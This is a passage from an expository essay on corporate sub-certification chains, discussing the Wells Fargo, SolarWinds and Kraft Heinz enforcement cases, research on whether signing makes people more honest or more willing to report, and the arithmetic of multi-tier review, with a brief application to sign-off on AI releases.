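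Wells Fargo knew that something was wrong but acted mostly against lower-level employees. Between 2011 and 2016 it dismissed more than 5,300 employees for breaches of sales ethics, but it rarely changed its sales goals. As of July 2014, it also investigated only one to five of every 10,000 employees whose activity had raised a red flag, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California's *Former Wells Fargo Executive Agrees to Plead Guilty to Obstructing Bank Examination*.

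#### What Tolstedt signed

The sub-certification process had many of the features that practitioners recommend. Each quarter Tolstedt received a draft of the report, with an outline of the changes and the parts that concerned her. The SEC alleged that she read these drafts closely and questioned her unit's controller about them. In late July 2014 she told the controller, "We need to watch how we use cross-sell."

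On or about August 6, 2014, she signed a statement to the chief executive and chief financial officer. In it she said that, to her knowledge, neither the information her unit had provided nor the draft report as a whole contained an untrue statement of a material fact or a misleading omission. The form defined "material", and she acknowledged in it that the two officers were relying on her. The report that went out that day put the metric at 6.17 products per household. She signed at least six more such statements by February 2016.

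In 2015, Tolstedt's staff worked out a version of the metric that counted only products customers actively used. In January 2016, she and her team showed it to the chief executive and the chief operating officer, using data from the third quarter of 2015. The published method gave 6.13, more than 18 percent higher than the new method's 5.17. The next month, Tolstedt sub-certified an annual report that put the metric at 6.11 and did not mention the alternative.

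If the SEC was right, Tolstedt read the report carefully, understood the problem and signed anyway, so more training or a longer deadline would have made no difference. Extra signatures from inside her unit might not have helped much either, because its finance and risk officers reported to her and often discussed information with her before passing it to head office. A form signed by someone who did not depend on her, or a test of how many accounts customers used, would have been a better check.

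#### What Stumpf had heard

Stumpf had several reasons to doubt Tolstedt's assurances. Arnall Golden Gregory's *SEC’s Investigation into Wells Fargo Concludes with Actions Against Senior Executives* describes the events. In late 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* reported that bankers were forging signatures and ordering credit cards without permission. In April 2015 Tolstedt gave the board's risk committee a presentation on the misconduct, and the committee's chairman complained to Stumpf that she had played it down. In May the City of Los Angeles sued the bank.

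Before Tolstedt's second presentation that month, Stumpf told her the committee would want to know how many employees the bank had dismissed. Her written materials described about 230 dismissals from one exercise but left out the more than 1,000 a year across the unit. In October, an outside consultant reported that the sales goals conflicted with what the bank said about its customer relationships. The chairman and another director then urged Stumpf to remove Tolstedt, but he kept her in the post and had her report to another executive.

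He went on certifying the reports. The SEC found, in an order against him quoted by the legal blog Cooley PubCo, that his reliance on assurances from Tolstedt and other senior officers "was unreasonable" and that he had failed "to ascertain that the assurances he received were credible and accurate." By January 2016 he had also seen the lower figure in a slide presentation, while the forms still contained assurances that nothing was wrong.

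The SEC (2020) announced both cases on November 13, 2020, and alleged different degrees of fault. It sued Tolstedt for fraud, alleging that she "knew or was reckless in not knowing" that the statements were false. It alleged that Stumpf should have known, and charged him under two provisions that require only negligence. Tolstedt was further down the chain but faced the graver accusation, which makes sense because she was closer to the facts. The charges against Stumpf also show the limits of reliance as a defence. The SEC had to prove only that a reasonable chief executive would have stopped trusting the person who was reassuring him, not that Stumpf had joined in a deception.

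#### Who paid

Both executives settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its claims, so no court tested the case about the sub-certifications. Tolstedt settled in May 2023 (SEC, *Former Wells Fargo Senior Executive Carrie Tolstedt Agrees to Settle*, 2023). Both also settled with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the bank's main regulator. BankersOnline's *Former Wells Fargo CEO banned and fined $17.5M* (2020) gives Stumpf's terms, and the OCC (2023) announced Tolstedt's.

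| | John Stumpf | Carrie Tolstedt |
|---|---|---|
| SEC penalty | $2.5 million | $3 million, plus about $1.9 million in repaid gains and interest |
| OCC penalty | $17.5 million | $17 million |
| Bans | Banking industry | Banking industry; serving as officer or director of a public company |
| Pay lost | About $41 million in stock awards forfeited and $28 million returned | About $65 million taken back |
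| Criminal sentence | None | Three years' probation, including six months' home confinement |

The chief executive and his subordinate each paid $20 million in penalties to the two regulators. By this measure, the chain did not shift blame from the chief executive to his subordinate.

Tolstedt was the only Wells Fargo executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, not to signing a false sub-certification. She had left figures on dismissals and resignations out of a memorandum that she knew would go to the OCC. Prosecutors sought a year in prison. According to American Banker's *No prison for Tolstedt in Wells Fargo scandal*, Judge Josephine Staton refused partly because they had charged nobody else, and said it would be unacceptable "to have one defendant bear the weight of this entire scandal."

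The authorities also took action against other executives and the bank itself. In January 2020, on the day it announced the settlement with Stumpf, the OCC (2020) brought charges against five other former executives. That September the OCC (2020) settled with three more, including the Community Bank's finance officer, who paid $925,000 and accepted a prohibition order. In January 2025, years after the first branch employees had lost their jobs, the OCC (2025) announced penalties against the unit's former risk officer and two former audit executives, whose job was to check the business. The bank paid $3 billion in a settlement with the SEC and the Department of Justice.

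It is hard to say how much the signatures contributed to the case against Tolstedt. The SEC also accused her of misleading investors in person at conferences in 2014 and 2016, so it could have sued her for fraud without them. The sub-certifications probably mattered most for the false quarterly and annual reports, which she did not certify to the public. The SEC (2020) charged her with aiding and abetting the bank's reporting violations, and her signed approval of each draft linked her directly to them.

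### SolarWinds and its security chief

Tolstedt ran the business whose figures she vouched for, whereas Timothy Brown, the head of security at the software company SolarWinds, had to vouch for protections that depended on many other people. Russian hackers hid malware in one of SolarWinds' monitoring products and used it to get into large companies and federal agencies. SolarWinds discovered the attack, known as SUNBURST, in December 2020.

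The SEC sued SolarWinds and Brown in October 2023. *SolarWinds Corporation*, an entry in NYU SEED's database of SEC cases, records the allegation that they concealed poor cybersecurity practices and growing risks from at least October 2018 to January 2021. The SEC amended its complaint in February 2024, after industry groups filed briefs criticizing the charges. Brown had signed sub-certifications but had not certified the company's SEC filings.

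*Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* (Pillay, Riely and von Moltke, 2024) describes how the judge treated these sub-certifications. On July 18, 2024, he dismissed most of the case, including the claim that the company's published description of its cybersecurity risks was misleading. In a footnote to that part of the ruling, he discussed a further defence for Brown. Only a person who "made" a false statement can be directly liable under the main fraud provision, and others had certified the filings. The judge noted, however, that this would not prevent a claim that Brown had aided and abetted a violation through the sub-certifications he signed.

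The footnote is a limited warning to anyone who signs such forms. The judge had already found that the risk description was not misleading, so there was no violation for Brown to have aided. He also found that the SEC had not alleged that Brown deliberately withheld information from the people who wrote it. Under that reasoning, a security chief who signs in good faith and passes on what he knows has a strong defence even if the published text proves inadequate.

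The fraud claim that survived concerned a Security Statement on the company's website and had little to do with the sub-certifications. The statement described strict access controls and complex passwords. According to the SEC, the company gave employees administrative rights far beyond what their jobs required, and the password to one of its servers was "solarwinds123". The judge found that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown knew of the contradiction, in part because he had given internal presentations about the weaknesses.

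The ruling also matters for chief executives, who must certify that their disclosure controls work. The SEC argued that these controls had failed because SolarWinds misclassified two security incidents in 2020 and because Brown did not pass on a weakness in its remote-access system in 2018. The judge dismissed this claim too. SolarWinds had a procedure for reporting important incidents to the executives responsible for disclosure, and the SEC had not alleged that the procedure was badly designed or often produced errors. On this view, failing to pass on one or two warnings does not make the whole system defective.

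#### The security profession's objection

The dispute over the case centres on Brown's presentations. In the SEC's view, they showed that a senior employee had described the company's defences differently to colleagues and to the public. Customers and investors could not inspect the company's passwords themselves, and the person best placed to correct the website was promoting it.

Many security chiefs feared that such lawsuits would discourage candour. Their job is to find weaknesses and persuade colleagues to pay for repairs, which usually means describing the weaknesses bluntly. If a regulator can later use those descriptions as proof of guilty knowledge, a cautious chief may raise problems by telephone or use milder words. The written record would then look cleaner, and an auditor would learn less from it.

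The objection has some force, but not equally for every record. Brown's presentations hurt him because the company was publishing something different. A security chief whose internal reports match the company's public statements gives a regulator little basis for a case. The danger is greater for someone who reports a weakness, has no power to change the public text, and is then asked to sub-certify it. That person would need to be able to report an exception and keep a copy of it.

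There is little evidence that candour has suffered. In *SEC voluntarily dismisses SolarWinds lawsuit*, Smalley quotes a company spokesperson who hoped the outcome would ease security chiefs' concerns about a "potential chilling effect". The spokesperson was speaking for a defendant, and the remark is evidence that security chiefs were worried, not that they wrote less.

The case ended without a trial when the parties filed the *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (SEC, 2025) on November 20, 2025. They agreed to a dismissal with prejudice, so the SEC can't sue again over the same conduct. The SEC said that it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. It did not concede that the suit was mistaken or promise not to bring a similar one. No court has ruled on whether Brown's sub-certifications made him liable.

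### False sub-certifications at Kraft Heinz

In September 2021 the SEC charged the food company Kraft Heinz and two of its former executives over supplier contracts that made the company's costs look lower than they were. The SEC alleged that Klaus Hofmann, the chief procurement officer, had approved several improper contracts despite warning signs and then certified that his division's financial statements were accurate and complete. It also faulted Eduardo Pelleissone, the former chief operating officer, for approving the company's accounts as a member of its disclosure committee.

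The company paid $62 million and Hofmann $100,000, without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC did not charge the chief executive, so individual blame stopped below the top of the chain. At Wells Fargo it reached the chief executive, who had received repeated warnings about the person whose assurances he relied on. Hofmann was also more like a typical sub-certifier than Tolstedt was. He did not present the company's strategy to investors, and the SEC's case against him rested on what he had approved and signed inside the company.

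### The cases that never reach a court

Enforcement cases are a poor guide to how often sub-certification fails. Regulators and investors sue when a published report looks false, so errors that sub-certification catches before publication don't lead to lawsuits. If the hypothetical contracts manager reports the doubtful $6 million sale and the accountants correct the figures in time, nobody outside the company hears of it.

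Regulators' lawsuits can show what a manager risks by signing and how a chain can fail, but not whether companies with chains publish fewer false reports than companies without them. Suppose that sub-certifiers at each of a thousand companies come across one serious error. Whether 50 or 950 of those errors get past the chains and reach the public, regulators have the staff to pursue only a few, and the resulting lawsuits might look much the same.

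The sample is also skewed because the SEC chooses cases it expects to win, and it has most reason to mention a sub-certification when the signer left other evidence of what he or she knew. It has less reason to pursue a manager who signed carelessly and left no such evidence than to pursue Tolstedt, with her emails and her alternative metric. Carelessness may therefore be much more common than the cases suggest.

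### Protection for a manager who refuses to sign

A manager who doubts a statement may fear retaliation from the employer more than action by the SEC. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act prohibits public companies from dismissing, demoting, threatening or otherwise punishing employees who report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or a breach of the SEC's rules. A report to a supervisor is enough. Employees must complain to the Department of Labor within 180 days, and those who win are entitled to reinstatement and back pay. In 2024 the Supreme Court made such claims easier to win by ruling that employees need to prove only that their report contributed to the employer's decision, not that the employer meant to retaliate.

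Section 806 protects people who provide information, and it does not mention refusing to sign. A manager who leaves the form blank may have provided none, and has a much weaker claim to protection than one who writes down what is wrong and sends it to a superior. This is another reason for companies to include a space for exceptions on the form, and for managers to use it.

The requirement of a reasonable belief is harder to meet, and Wallace, the Tesoro vice president, lost his whistleblower case on that point. But an exception is most useful early, when the manager only suspects a problem and someone else can check it. The contracts manager reported that she had only a salesman's word for the right of return. If her employer punished her for that, she might struggle to persuade a court that she reasonably believed the company had broken the law, because she had reported only that she did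 not know. A company that wants to hear such doubts would have to promise its managers more protection than Section 806 gives them.

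## Does signing make managers more careful or more willing to speak up?

Section 806 helps only managers who have already decided to speak up. A company that builds a sub-certification chain hopes it will also make managers check before they sign and lead people who know of a problem to report it. Researchers have tested the effect on reporting more directly than the effect on checking, and the results are less encouraging than the popularity of these chains would suggest.

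A sub-certification chain could do a company more harm than good if it made employees less inclined to report fraud. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* (2026), a review of research, cites figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners showing that tips uncover 43 percent of detected occupational fraud cases, internal audit 14 percent and management review 13 percent. Employees supply 52 percent of the tips, so about 22 percent of detected cases start with an employee's report, more than internal auditors find. The figures leave out fraud that nobody detected.

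### When the wrongdoer has signed

Employees who know of a fraud often work for the person committing it. *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery* (Lowe, Pope and Samuels, 2015) describes an experiment on this problem. Participants considered a case in which a subordinate knew that a superior had misappropriated assets, meaning that he had stolen or misused company property. The researchers varied whether the superior had signed a sub-certification saying that there was no fraud, and whether the fraud came to light before or after the company filed its reports with the SEC. Each participant saw only one of the four resulting versions, so nobody could compare versions and adjust an answer to fit.

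The researchers measured how personally responsible participants felt for reporting the fraud, how responsive they expected management to be, and how strongly they intended to report. They predicted that subordinates whose superior had signed would feel less responsible and so be less inclined to report. They also predicted that subordinates would be less inclined to report once the reports had gone to the SEC, because they would expect management to take less interest in investigating.

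As predicted, participants felt less personal responsibility and were less inclined to report when the superior had signed. The timing of the discovery did not affect their intentions or what they expected of management, although the study had predicted it would.

Feelings of personal responsibility explained part of the link between the signature and the intention to report (partial mediation). Fear is one possible explanation for the rest. A subordinate who reports a superior who has signed is accusing him of lying to the company as well as stealing from it, and may expect a harder fight. The evidence is stronger for the effect of the signature than for the role of responsibility, because the researchers controlled who saw a signature but only measured how responsible people felt. Some other difference between participants could have affected both their sense of responsibility and their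 willingness to report.

Suppose the division head at the hypothetical scanner company had himself promised the hospitals a right of return, hidden it, and signed a clean form. A clerk in his division has seen the email. Without the chain, the clerk might think nobody will deal with the matter unless he does. The company wanted the chain to make one named person responsible, but it also lets the clerk tell himself that he isn't responsible, because the division head has formally answered for the division's sales and will take the consequences.

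This complicates an argument for the chain, that silence is harder to excuse once a manager has signed a clean form. The argument applies only to people who sign, and few companies in EY's survey ask ordinary managers to do so, so many of the people who might witness a fraud sign nothing. Lowe and colleagues varied the wrongdoer's signature and not the witness's, so their experiment can't show whether signing his own form would have made the clerk more willing to speak up. Having to sign might restore his sense of responsibility, but it might also put him under pressure to sign the same clean statement as his boss.

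The result on timing is mildly good news for companies. Participants did not seem to think that if an employee learned of a fraud in June, nobody would want to reopen a report filed in May. But one experiment that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists, and a real employee might know from experience how management treats late reports.

#### How much weight the experiment can bear

Other research supports the idea that responsibility matters. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviews 217 studies of people's intentions to report wrongdoing, with 289,458 participants, and lists personal responsibility among the factors associated with those intentions.

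Most of this research asks about imagined situations. Of the 217 studies, 117 gave people a specific scenario and asked what they would do, while only 30 looked at intentions during past events. Saying on a questionnaire that you would report fraud carries no risk, so the studies probably overstate how many people would report a real one. This is less of a problem for Lowe's finding, which is a difference between groups who all answered hypothetically. If everyone exaggerated by about the same amount, the difference would remain. It would be misleading only if signing affected people's answers and their real behavior differently.

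The review also gives companies little reason to assume that senior staff are the most willing to speak up. One study found stronger intentions to report among senior staff than among middle or lower-level employees, but four found that supervisors and other lower-level staff were more willing to report than senior managers. Another found that Americans and Canadians were less likely to report people with more power, but Mexicans were not. A chain that collects most of its signatures from senior vice presidents may therefore miss some of the people most willing to object.

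### Signing again next quarter

A signature may also affect how readily people correct their own mistakes. People often put more money into a losing project because of what they have already spent on it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment. People who have signed for a decision could similarly feel bound to defend it.

This would matter a lot for sub-certification, because managers sign every quarter. A manager who signed a clean form in April and discovers in July that it was wrong has to report the problem and explain the April form. Carrie Tolstedt signed at least seven sub-certifications at Wells Fargo in about 18 months. The record doesn't show whether the early ones made the later ones easier to sign, but each additional one would have made a correction more embarrassing.

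A company could easily misread its own records on this point. Suppose 200 managers each run a failing project, and 100 of them, chosen at random, must sign if they want to continue. In the first quarter, 50 of these managers sign and continue, while 70 of the other 100 continue without signing. In the second quarter, 45 managers in each group continue again. That is 90 percent of those who signed and 64 percent of those who continued without signing, so signing seems to have made managers more stubborn.

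But in each group, 45 managers out of 100 kept their projects going throughout. Perhaps they were determined to continue whatever happened, and having to sign led some undecided managers to stop a quarter earlier. In that case, signing saved money and made no one more determined to continue. To separate the two explanations, the company would have to randomly reassign who must sign in the second quarter.

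### Does it help to sign at the top of the form?

For several years, signing a form before filling it in seemed to make people more honest. In 2012, Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that people told the truth more often if they signed a statement of honesty at the top of a form than if they signed at the bottom. They proposed that signing first brings ethics to mind while people can still act on it. The paper had two laboratory studies and a field experiment with 13,488 participants, run at a car insurer. A company could have applied the idea to its sub-certification forms by moving the signature line.

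The laboratory result failed first. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020), the five original researchers and two others ran five related experiments and found no benefit from signing first. They then repeated one of the original laboratory studies with a large sample and a plan registered in advance, and again found no benefit.

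In August 2021, Data Colada, a blog on the reliability of behavioural research, published evidence that someone had fabricated the insurance data in the field experiment. Outside researchers had uncovered most of that evidence. The journal retracted the paper on September 13, 2021, according to Mazar's note on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers post information about the data behind their joint papers. The retraction notice cited the bloggers' evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. In 2023, Data Colada's *Clusterfake* also questioned the data from the first laboratory study. Companies no longer have a good reason to expect people to be more honest when they sign at the top of a form than at the bottom.

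#### A signature compared with none

These failures concern where people sign. They do not settle whether signing is better than not signing, which is the comparison that matters to a company deciding whether to have sub-certifications at all. Mazar points out in a note that the direct replication had no group that signed nothing.

*Collective Honesty?* (2021) reports an experiment that compared people who signed a form with people who did not. Participants solved number puzzles and then wrote on a receipt how many they had solved, while the researchers kept a record of the true number. Among people working alone, 9 of the 23 whose receipt had no signature line claimed too many (39 percent), compared with 2 of the 20 who signed at the top (10 percent). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.039), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4 times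 in 100. But one more false claim among the signers would have raised the p-value to about 0.10, above the usual limit of 0.05, and 43 people are too few to support a policy.

Larger studies suggest a smaller effect. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (2023) draws on seven preregistered studies and concludes that a written promise to behave honestly might slightly reduce cheating. It adds that effects in dishonesty research are probably smaller than earlier decades of work reported. It also tested whether people who feel committed to one another cheat more, and found no credible evidence that they do.

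Even if this effect is real, it solves only part of the problem. A person who has just solved seven puzzles knows that the answer is seven, so signing can make the report more accurate only by discouraging a lie. A division head who signs that all sales belong in the quarter may not know whether they do, so he can be honest and still be wrong. To make the form reliable, he has to read contracts and question salesmen, and a reminder to be honest doesn't give him the time or skill to do that. The puzzle experiments are therefore weak evidence about careless signing, which may be more common in a real chain than lying.

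### What companies reported after 2002

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly studied what companies disclose rather than what individual managers sign. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to report each year on whether the company's controls over financial reporting work. The report must disclose any material weakness, meaning a gap in those controls that could reasonably let a material error through. When a company later corrects its accounts, readers can roughly test its earlier reports by checking whether they warned of a weakness.

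Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, applied this test to companies whose errors they could link to weak controls. Only a minority had acknowledged their weaknesses while their accounts were wrong. A later study by the same two researchers and Biyu Wu, *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?*, covered 659 companies that filed corrections between November 2004, when the reporting requirement took effect, and the end of 2010. According to Global Compliance News, 134 of them, about 20 percent, had reported material weaknesses before announcing the correction.

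During these years every chief executive and chief financial officer also had to certify each quarter that they had evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. The other 525 companies announced corrections without first publishing such a warning. Some of their officers may have hidden a weakness they knew about. Others may never have heard of it, which is the failure that sub-certification is supposed to prevent. Some weaknesses may have become clear to anyone only after the error came out.

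Rice and Weber found that companies that needed to raise money from outside were less likely to report their existing weaknesses. This is a hint that incentives played a part, because a company about to sell shares or borrow has a reason to avoid bad news. But fast-growing companies also need outside money and may outgrow their accounting systems without noticing, so the finding does not prove concealment.

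The share of companies that reported their weaknesses in time also fell over the years, which is disappointing if certification was supposed to improve with practice. The decline could have a harmless cause. Companies may have fixed the obvious weaknesses first, so those that still had to correct their accounts later were the ones with hard-to-find weaknesses.

#### The price of an early warning

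The later study also compared companies that had warned of a weakness with those that had not. According to a summary from the American Accounting Association, advance notice increased the likelihood of SEC action by about 6 percent, and class action lawsuits were 5 to 10 percent more likely. Top managers were 15 to 26 percent more likely to leave, and auditors 6 to 9 percent. The study attributes the SEC's interest to the fact that a published warning makes it "difficult for management to claim they were unaware" of the problem.

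This is the sceptics' argument about sub-certification on a larger scale. A reported exception gives the executive the knowledge that makes signing dangerous, and here the companies that put their knowledge on record seem to have fared worse. An executive who has noticed this pattern might prefer forms that list no exceptions. A manager who reported one would then create a problem for her superiors as well as herself, and could expect them to resent it.

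But the comparison makes candour look more risky than it probably is. Companies that reported weaknesses may have attracted more lawsuits because their weaknesses were worse. The sample also includes only companies that had to correct their accounts, so it leaves out those that avoided publishing an error by reporting a weakness and fixing it. Such companies may well outnumber the ones that gave a warning and still had to correct their accounts.

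#### Why the field studies cannot isolate sub-certification

The effect of sub-certifications would be hard to measure even with a perfect study of these disclosures. Sarbanes-Oxley introduced executive certifications, new criminal penalties, the recovery of bonuses and whistleblower protection together. If reports became more accurate after 2002, any of these could be the cause, as could greater caution after Enron and WorldCom. If most weaknesses still went unreported, even more might have gone unreported without the chains.

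Ideally, researchers would compare companies that have sub-certification chains with similar companies that don't. But companies rarely publish their forms, so outsiders can't easily tell which ones have chains. The few larger companies without them probably differ in other ways too, perhaps because they are simpler businesses whose chief executives can check more for themselves.

A change of chief executive is easier to observe than the behaviour of managers. *The Certification Effect of New Legislation* (Pozner, Mohliver and Moore, 2022), for example, examines how far chief executives were held accountable for misconduct after the Act. But whether a company replaces its chief executive is a poor guide to whether a contracts manager two tiers down checked for a right of return before she signed.

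A large company could produce better evidence than puzzles or questionnaires can, because it could test actual work under real consequences. It could introduce sub-certifications in half of its divisions, chosen at random, and have internal auditors examine the same number of transactions in every division a year later. If signing makes managers more careful, the auditors should find fewer errors in the divisions with sub-certifications. The company could also count calls to its hotline to see whether people below the signers had become less willing to speak up.

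### What the results support together

The evidence gives little reason to trust a statement much more because someone has signed it. At best, it suggests that signing discourages some deliberate lies. One small experiment found a large effect of this kind, but the larger preregistered studies of honesty oaths found only a small one, and none of them tested whether people check more before they sign. Companies that rely on sub-certifications should therefore value them for the information they contain, such as an exception with an amount and a date, rather than for any effect signing might have on honesty.

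The risk that employees will stay silent deserves more attention than it usually gets. Lowe's finding comes from one experiment, but a company can guard against this risk with little effort. It can tell employees that a superior's signature does not relieve them of the duty to report, and give them a way to do so without going through the superior. *Whistleblowing in financial practice* notes that organizations with hotlines are nearly twice as likely to detect fraud through a tip, though they may also take fraud more seriously in general.

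Managers also need to be able to correct an earlier form without disgrace. Whether or not signing makes people more committed to a mistake, a manager who expects to be punished for wrongly reporting no problems last quarter has a strong reason to sign another form reporting none. Each form could include a question about whether the manager would now change any earlier answers, which would make corrections routine.

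None of these studies involved an AI developer, so applying them to a release decision is an inference. The closest parallel to Lowe's experiment would be a researcher who knows that her team skipped a safety test and learns that its leader has signed a statement that the tests are complete. She might feel that the problem is now the leader's. But she would be worried about possible harm to the public rather than misused company property, which could make her more willing to speak up.

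## When do extra layers of sign-off catch more errors?

An extra tier in a sub-certification chain can help catch defects, even if signing does little to make any one manager more careful, because one more person may notice them. But people in the chain also carry bad news upward, and an extra tier usually makes that harder, since a warning from the bottom has to get past one more person.

### Three reviewers and one defect

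Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how much depends on what the reviewers do. Suppose a draft report contains a defect, such as the hospital sale that the scanner company may have recorded too early, and three people review the draft in turn. A careful reviewer catches half of all defects.

| What the three reviewers do | Calculation | Defects that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All three check carefully and independently | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12.5% |
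| One checks, and the upper two only confirm that a signature exists | 0.5 × 1 × 1 | 50% |
| All three relax, and each catches a fifth | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | 51.2% |
| All three check carefully, but in 30% of cases they rely on the same faulty test and miss everything | (0.7 × 0.125) + 0.3 | 38.75% |

One careful reviewer working alone would let 50 percent of defects through, and adding two superiors who only look for a signature would not change that. Three relaxed reviewers do slightly worse than one careful one, but only if they relax a great deal. If each still caught 40 percent of defects, only 21.6 percent would get past all three.

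### Hierarchies as filters

The table's first row resembles the way economists have modelled hierarchies. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) assumes that reviewers sometimes accept bad projects and reject good ones. It compares a hierarchy, in which a project goes ahead only if every reviewer approves it, with a "polyarchy", in which any one reviewer can approve it. If two reviewers each independently approve a project with probability p, the hierarchy approves it with probability p² and the polyarchy with probability 2p − p². The hierarchy's probability is lower unless p is 0 or 1, so it lets through fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

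A sub-certification chain works like a hierarchy if any signer can hold up the report by raising an exception. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 reports are defective, and that each reviewer stops half of the defective reports and a tenth of the sound ones. A single reviewer stops 5 defective reports and 9 sound ones. Three reviewers stop almost 9 defective reports and about 24 sound ones. The company catches more defects, but the share of stopped reports that are defective falls from 36 percent to 26 percent.

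Those false alarms do less harm in a chain than in the economists' model, where a rejection ends the project. In a chain, an exception leads to an inquiry, and a sound report can go out once someone answers the question. Still, executives who find that three in four objections are unfounded may start to discourage them, especially in the last days before a filing.

### Why reviewers slacken

The arithmetic for careful reviewers assumes that people work just as hard when colleagues join them. Sagan (2004) challenged this assumption in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that more guards might reduce security, for three reasons. A single flaw can defeat several safeguards at once, which engineers call common-mode error. Guards may shirk because they expect others to do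 the work. And an organization that feels safer may overcompensate by taking more risks. In a company, overcompensation might mean closing the books faster because fifty managers will sign.

Sagan illustrated shirking with a model in which one guard is 75 percent effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards act independently, their combined effectiveness is 84 percent with two guards, 76 percent with four, 56 percent with five (worse than one guard alone) and zero with six.

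These figures depend heavily on how fast effort is assumed to fall. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each new guard leaves the others with 85 percent of their previous effectiveness. The total then climbs to about 92 percent at five guards and declines only slowly. With a multiplier of 95 percent, it rises to almost 100 percent and stays there well beyond fifteen guards. Bunn pointed out that nobody had published data on which curve is right, and that people who run such facilities evidently don't believe effort collapses at six guards, because they employ many more. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) later simulated a security system as it gained guards and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. But a simulation's results follow from its assumptions, so this one doesn't supply the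 missing data either.

Bunn also argued that numbers can make people braver. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, but they might stay and fight if the force were larger. Similarly, a manager in a sign-off chain may be more willing to put a doubt in writing if she expects two colleagues to raise it too than if she expects to object alone.

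#### Evidence from people who check things

Experiments on routine checking give some support to Sagan's worry. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, participants watched an automated system for failures, either alone or with a partner. Those who shared the task and expected no feedback on their own performance made fewer cross-checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than those who worked alone. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. Even combined, a pair's results were no better than one person's. When partners expected individual feedback, they worked about as hard as people on their own, and pairs did better than individuals.

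People may also ease off when someone, or something, has checked before them. In the Technical University of Berlin study *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people who searched for defects after a robot had done so found 3.3 on average, against 4.2 for people working alone, according to Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023). An upper tier in a chain is in a similar position because it always follows somebody else's check. However, a backup does not always weaken effort. Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, found in an error-checking task that backups could either strengthen or obscure accountability, depending on the backup's status.

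Many hospitals require two nurses to check a dose of medicine before a patient receives it. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations in which nurses carried out the second check more than 90 percent of the time, but only about 1 percent of the checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's words or behavior suggested to the second what to find, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors. An auditor who only counted signatures would have seen nearly complete compliance and missed the lack of independence.

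Nurses have reasons for doing this. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's units where a rule required two signatures and the researchers judged the checking "performative at best". Staff were short of time, and they knew the medicines and the patients. One nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". A manager who gets the same sub-certification form every quarter could easily reason the same way.

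### When everyone relies on the same test

Diligent reviewers can still all miss the same defect if they rely on the same test. In the table's last row, each reviewer works as hard as before, but in 30 percent of cases all three depend on a test that can't detect the defect. A fourth reviewer like them would reduce the share of defects that get through only from 38.75 to about 34 percent, and even a hundred more could not bring it below 30 percent. If the fourth reviewer instead used separate evidence and caught half of the remaining defects, the share would fall to about 19 percent.

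Shared evidence is easy to overlook because the signers may come from different departments. At the scanner company, the contracts manager, the controller and the general counsel might all rely on the same signed contract, which would not include a salesman's promise of a right of return. Several people who sign for an AI release might likewise rely on one set of test results. This is an inference from the arithmetic, which does not establish how often it happens.

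Engineers know how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Sah (1991) describes a theorem by Moore and Shannon that enough components, each working some of the time, can form a completely reliable system. But this requires an infinite number of components, which for an economist means an infinite cost. The theorem also requires the components to fail independently, so it doesn't apply to people who read the same file.

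### Carrying bad news upward

Extra tiers also make a warning less likely to reach the top. If each of four tiers has an 80 percent chance of passing a warning on, the warning has about a 41 percent chance (0.8⁴) of getting through all four, compared with 80 percent for a single tier. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. The division head who shortened the contracts manager's exception to "one customer contract under review" may have thought he was passing it on.

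This loss matters less if a lower tier can solve the problem itself. But if the problem extends to other divisions, or the division head who should report it also caused it, more tiers make it less likely that anyone with the power to act will hear of it.

A company can improve the odds without removing tiers. If each tier passed on 95 percent of warnings, 81 percent would reach the top. A direct route also helps, even without that improvement. If the contracts manager used a separate line to the disclosure committee half the time, regardless of what happened to her form, her warning would have about a 70 percent chance of arriving by at least one route.

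### The problem of many hands

Layers also make it harder to say who should have caught a defect. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible for it. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the organization as a whole. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He proposed asking whether each person helped cause the result, and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

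Thompson was writing about blame after the event, but the problem can also reduce effort beforehand, because someone who expects the blame to be spread among twenty signers has less reason to look closely. Signers at each tier also have an excuse, since a manager can say that her superior reviewed the form and the superior can say that he relied on her.

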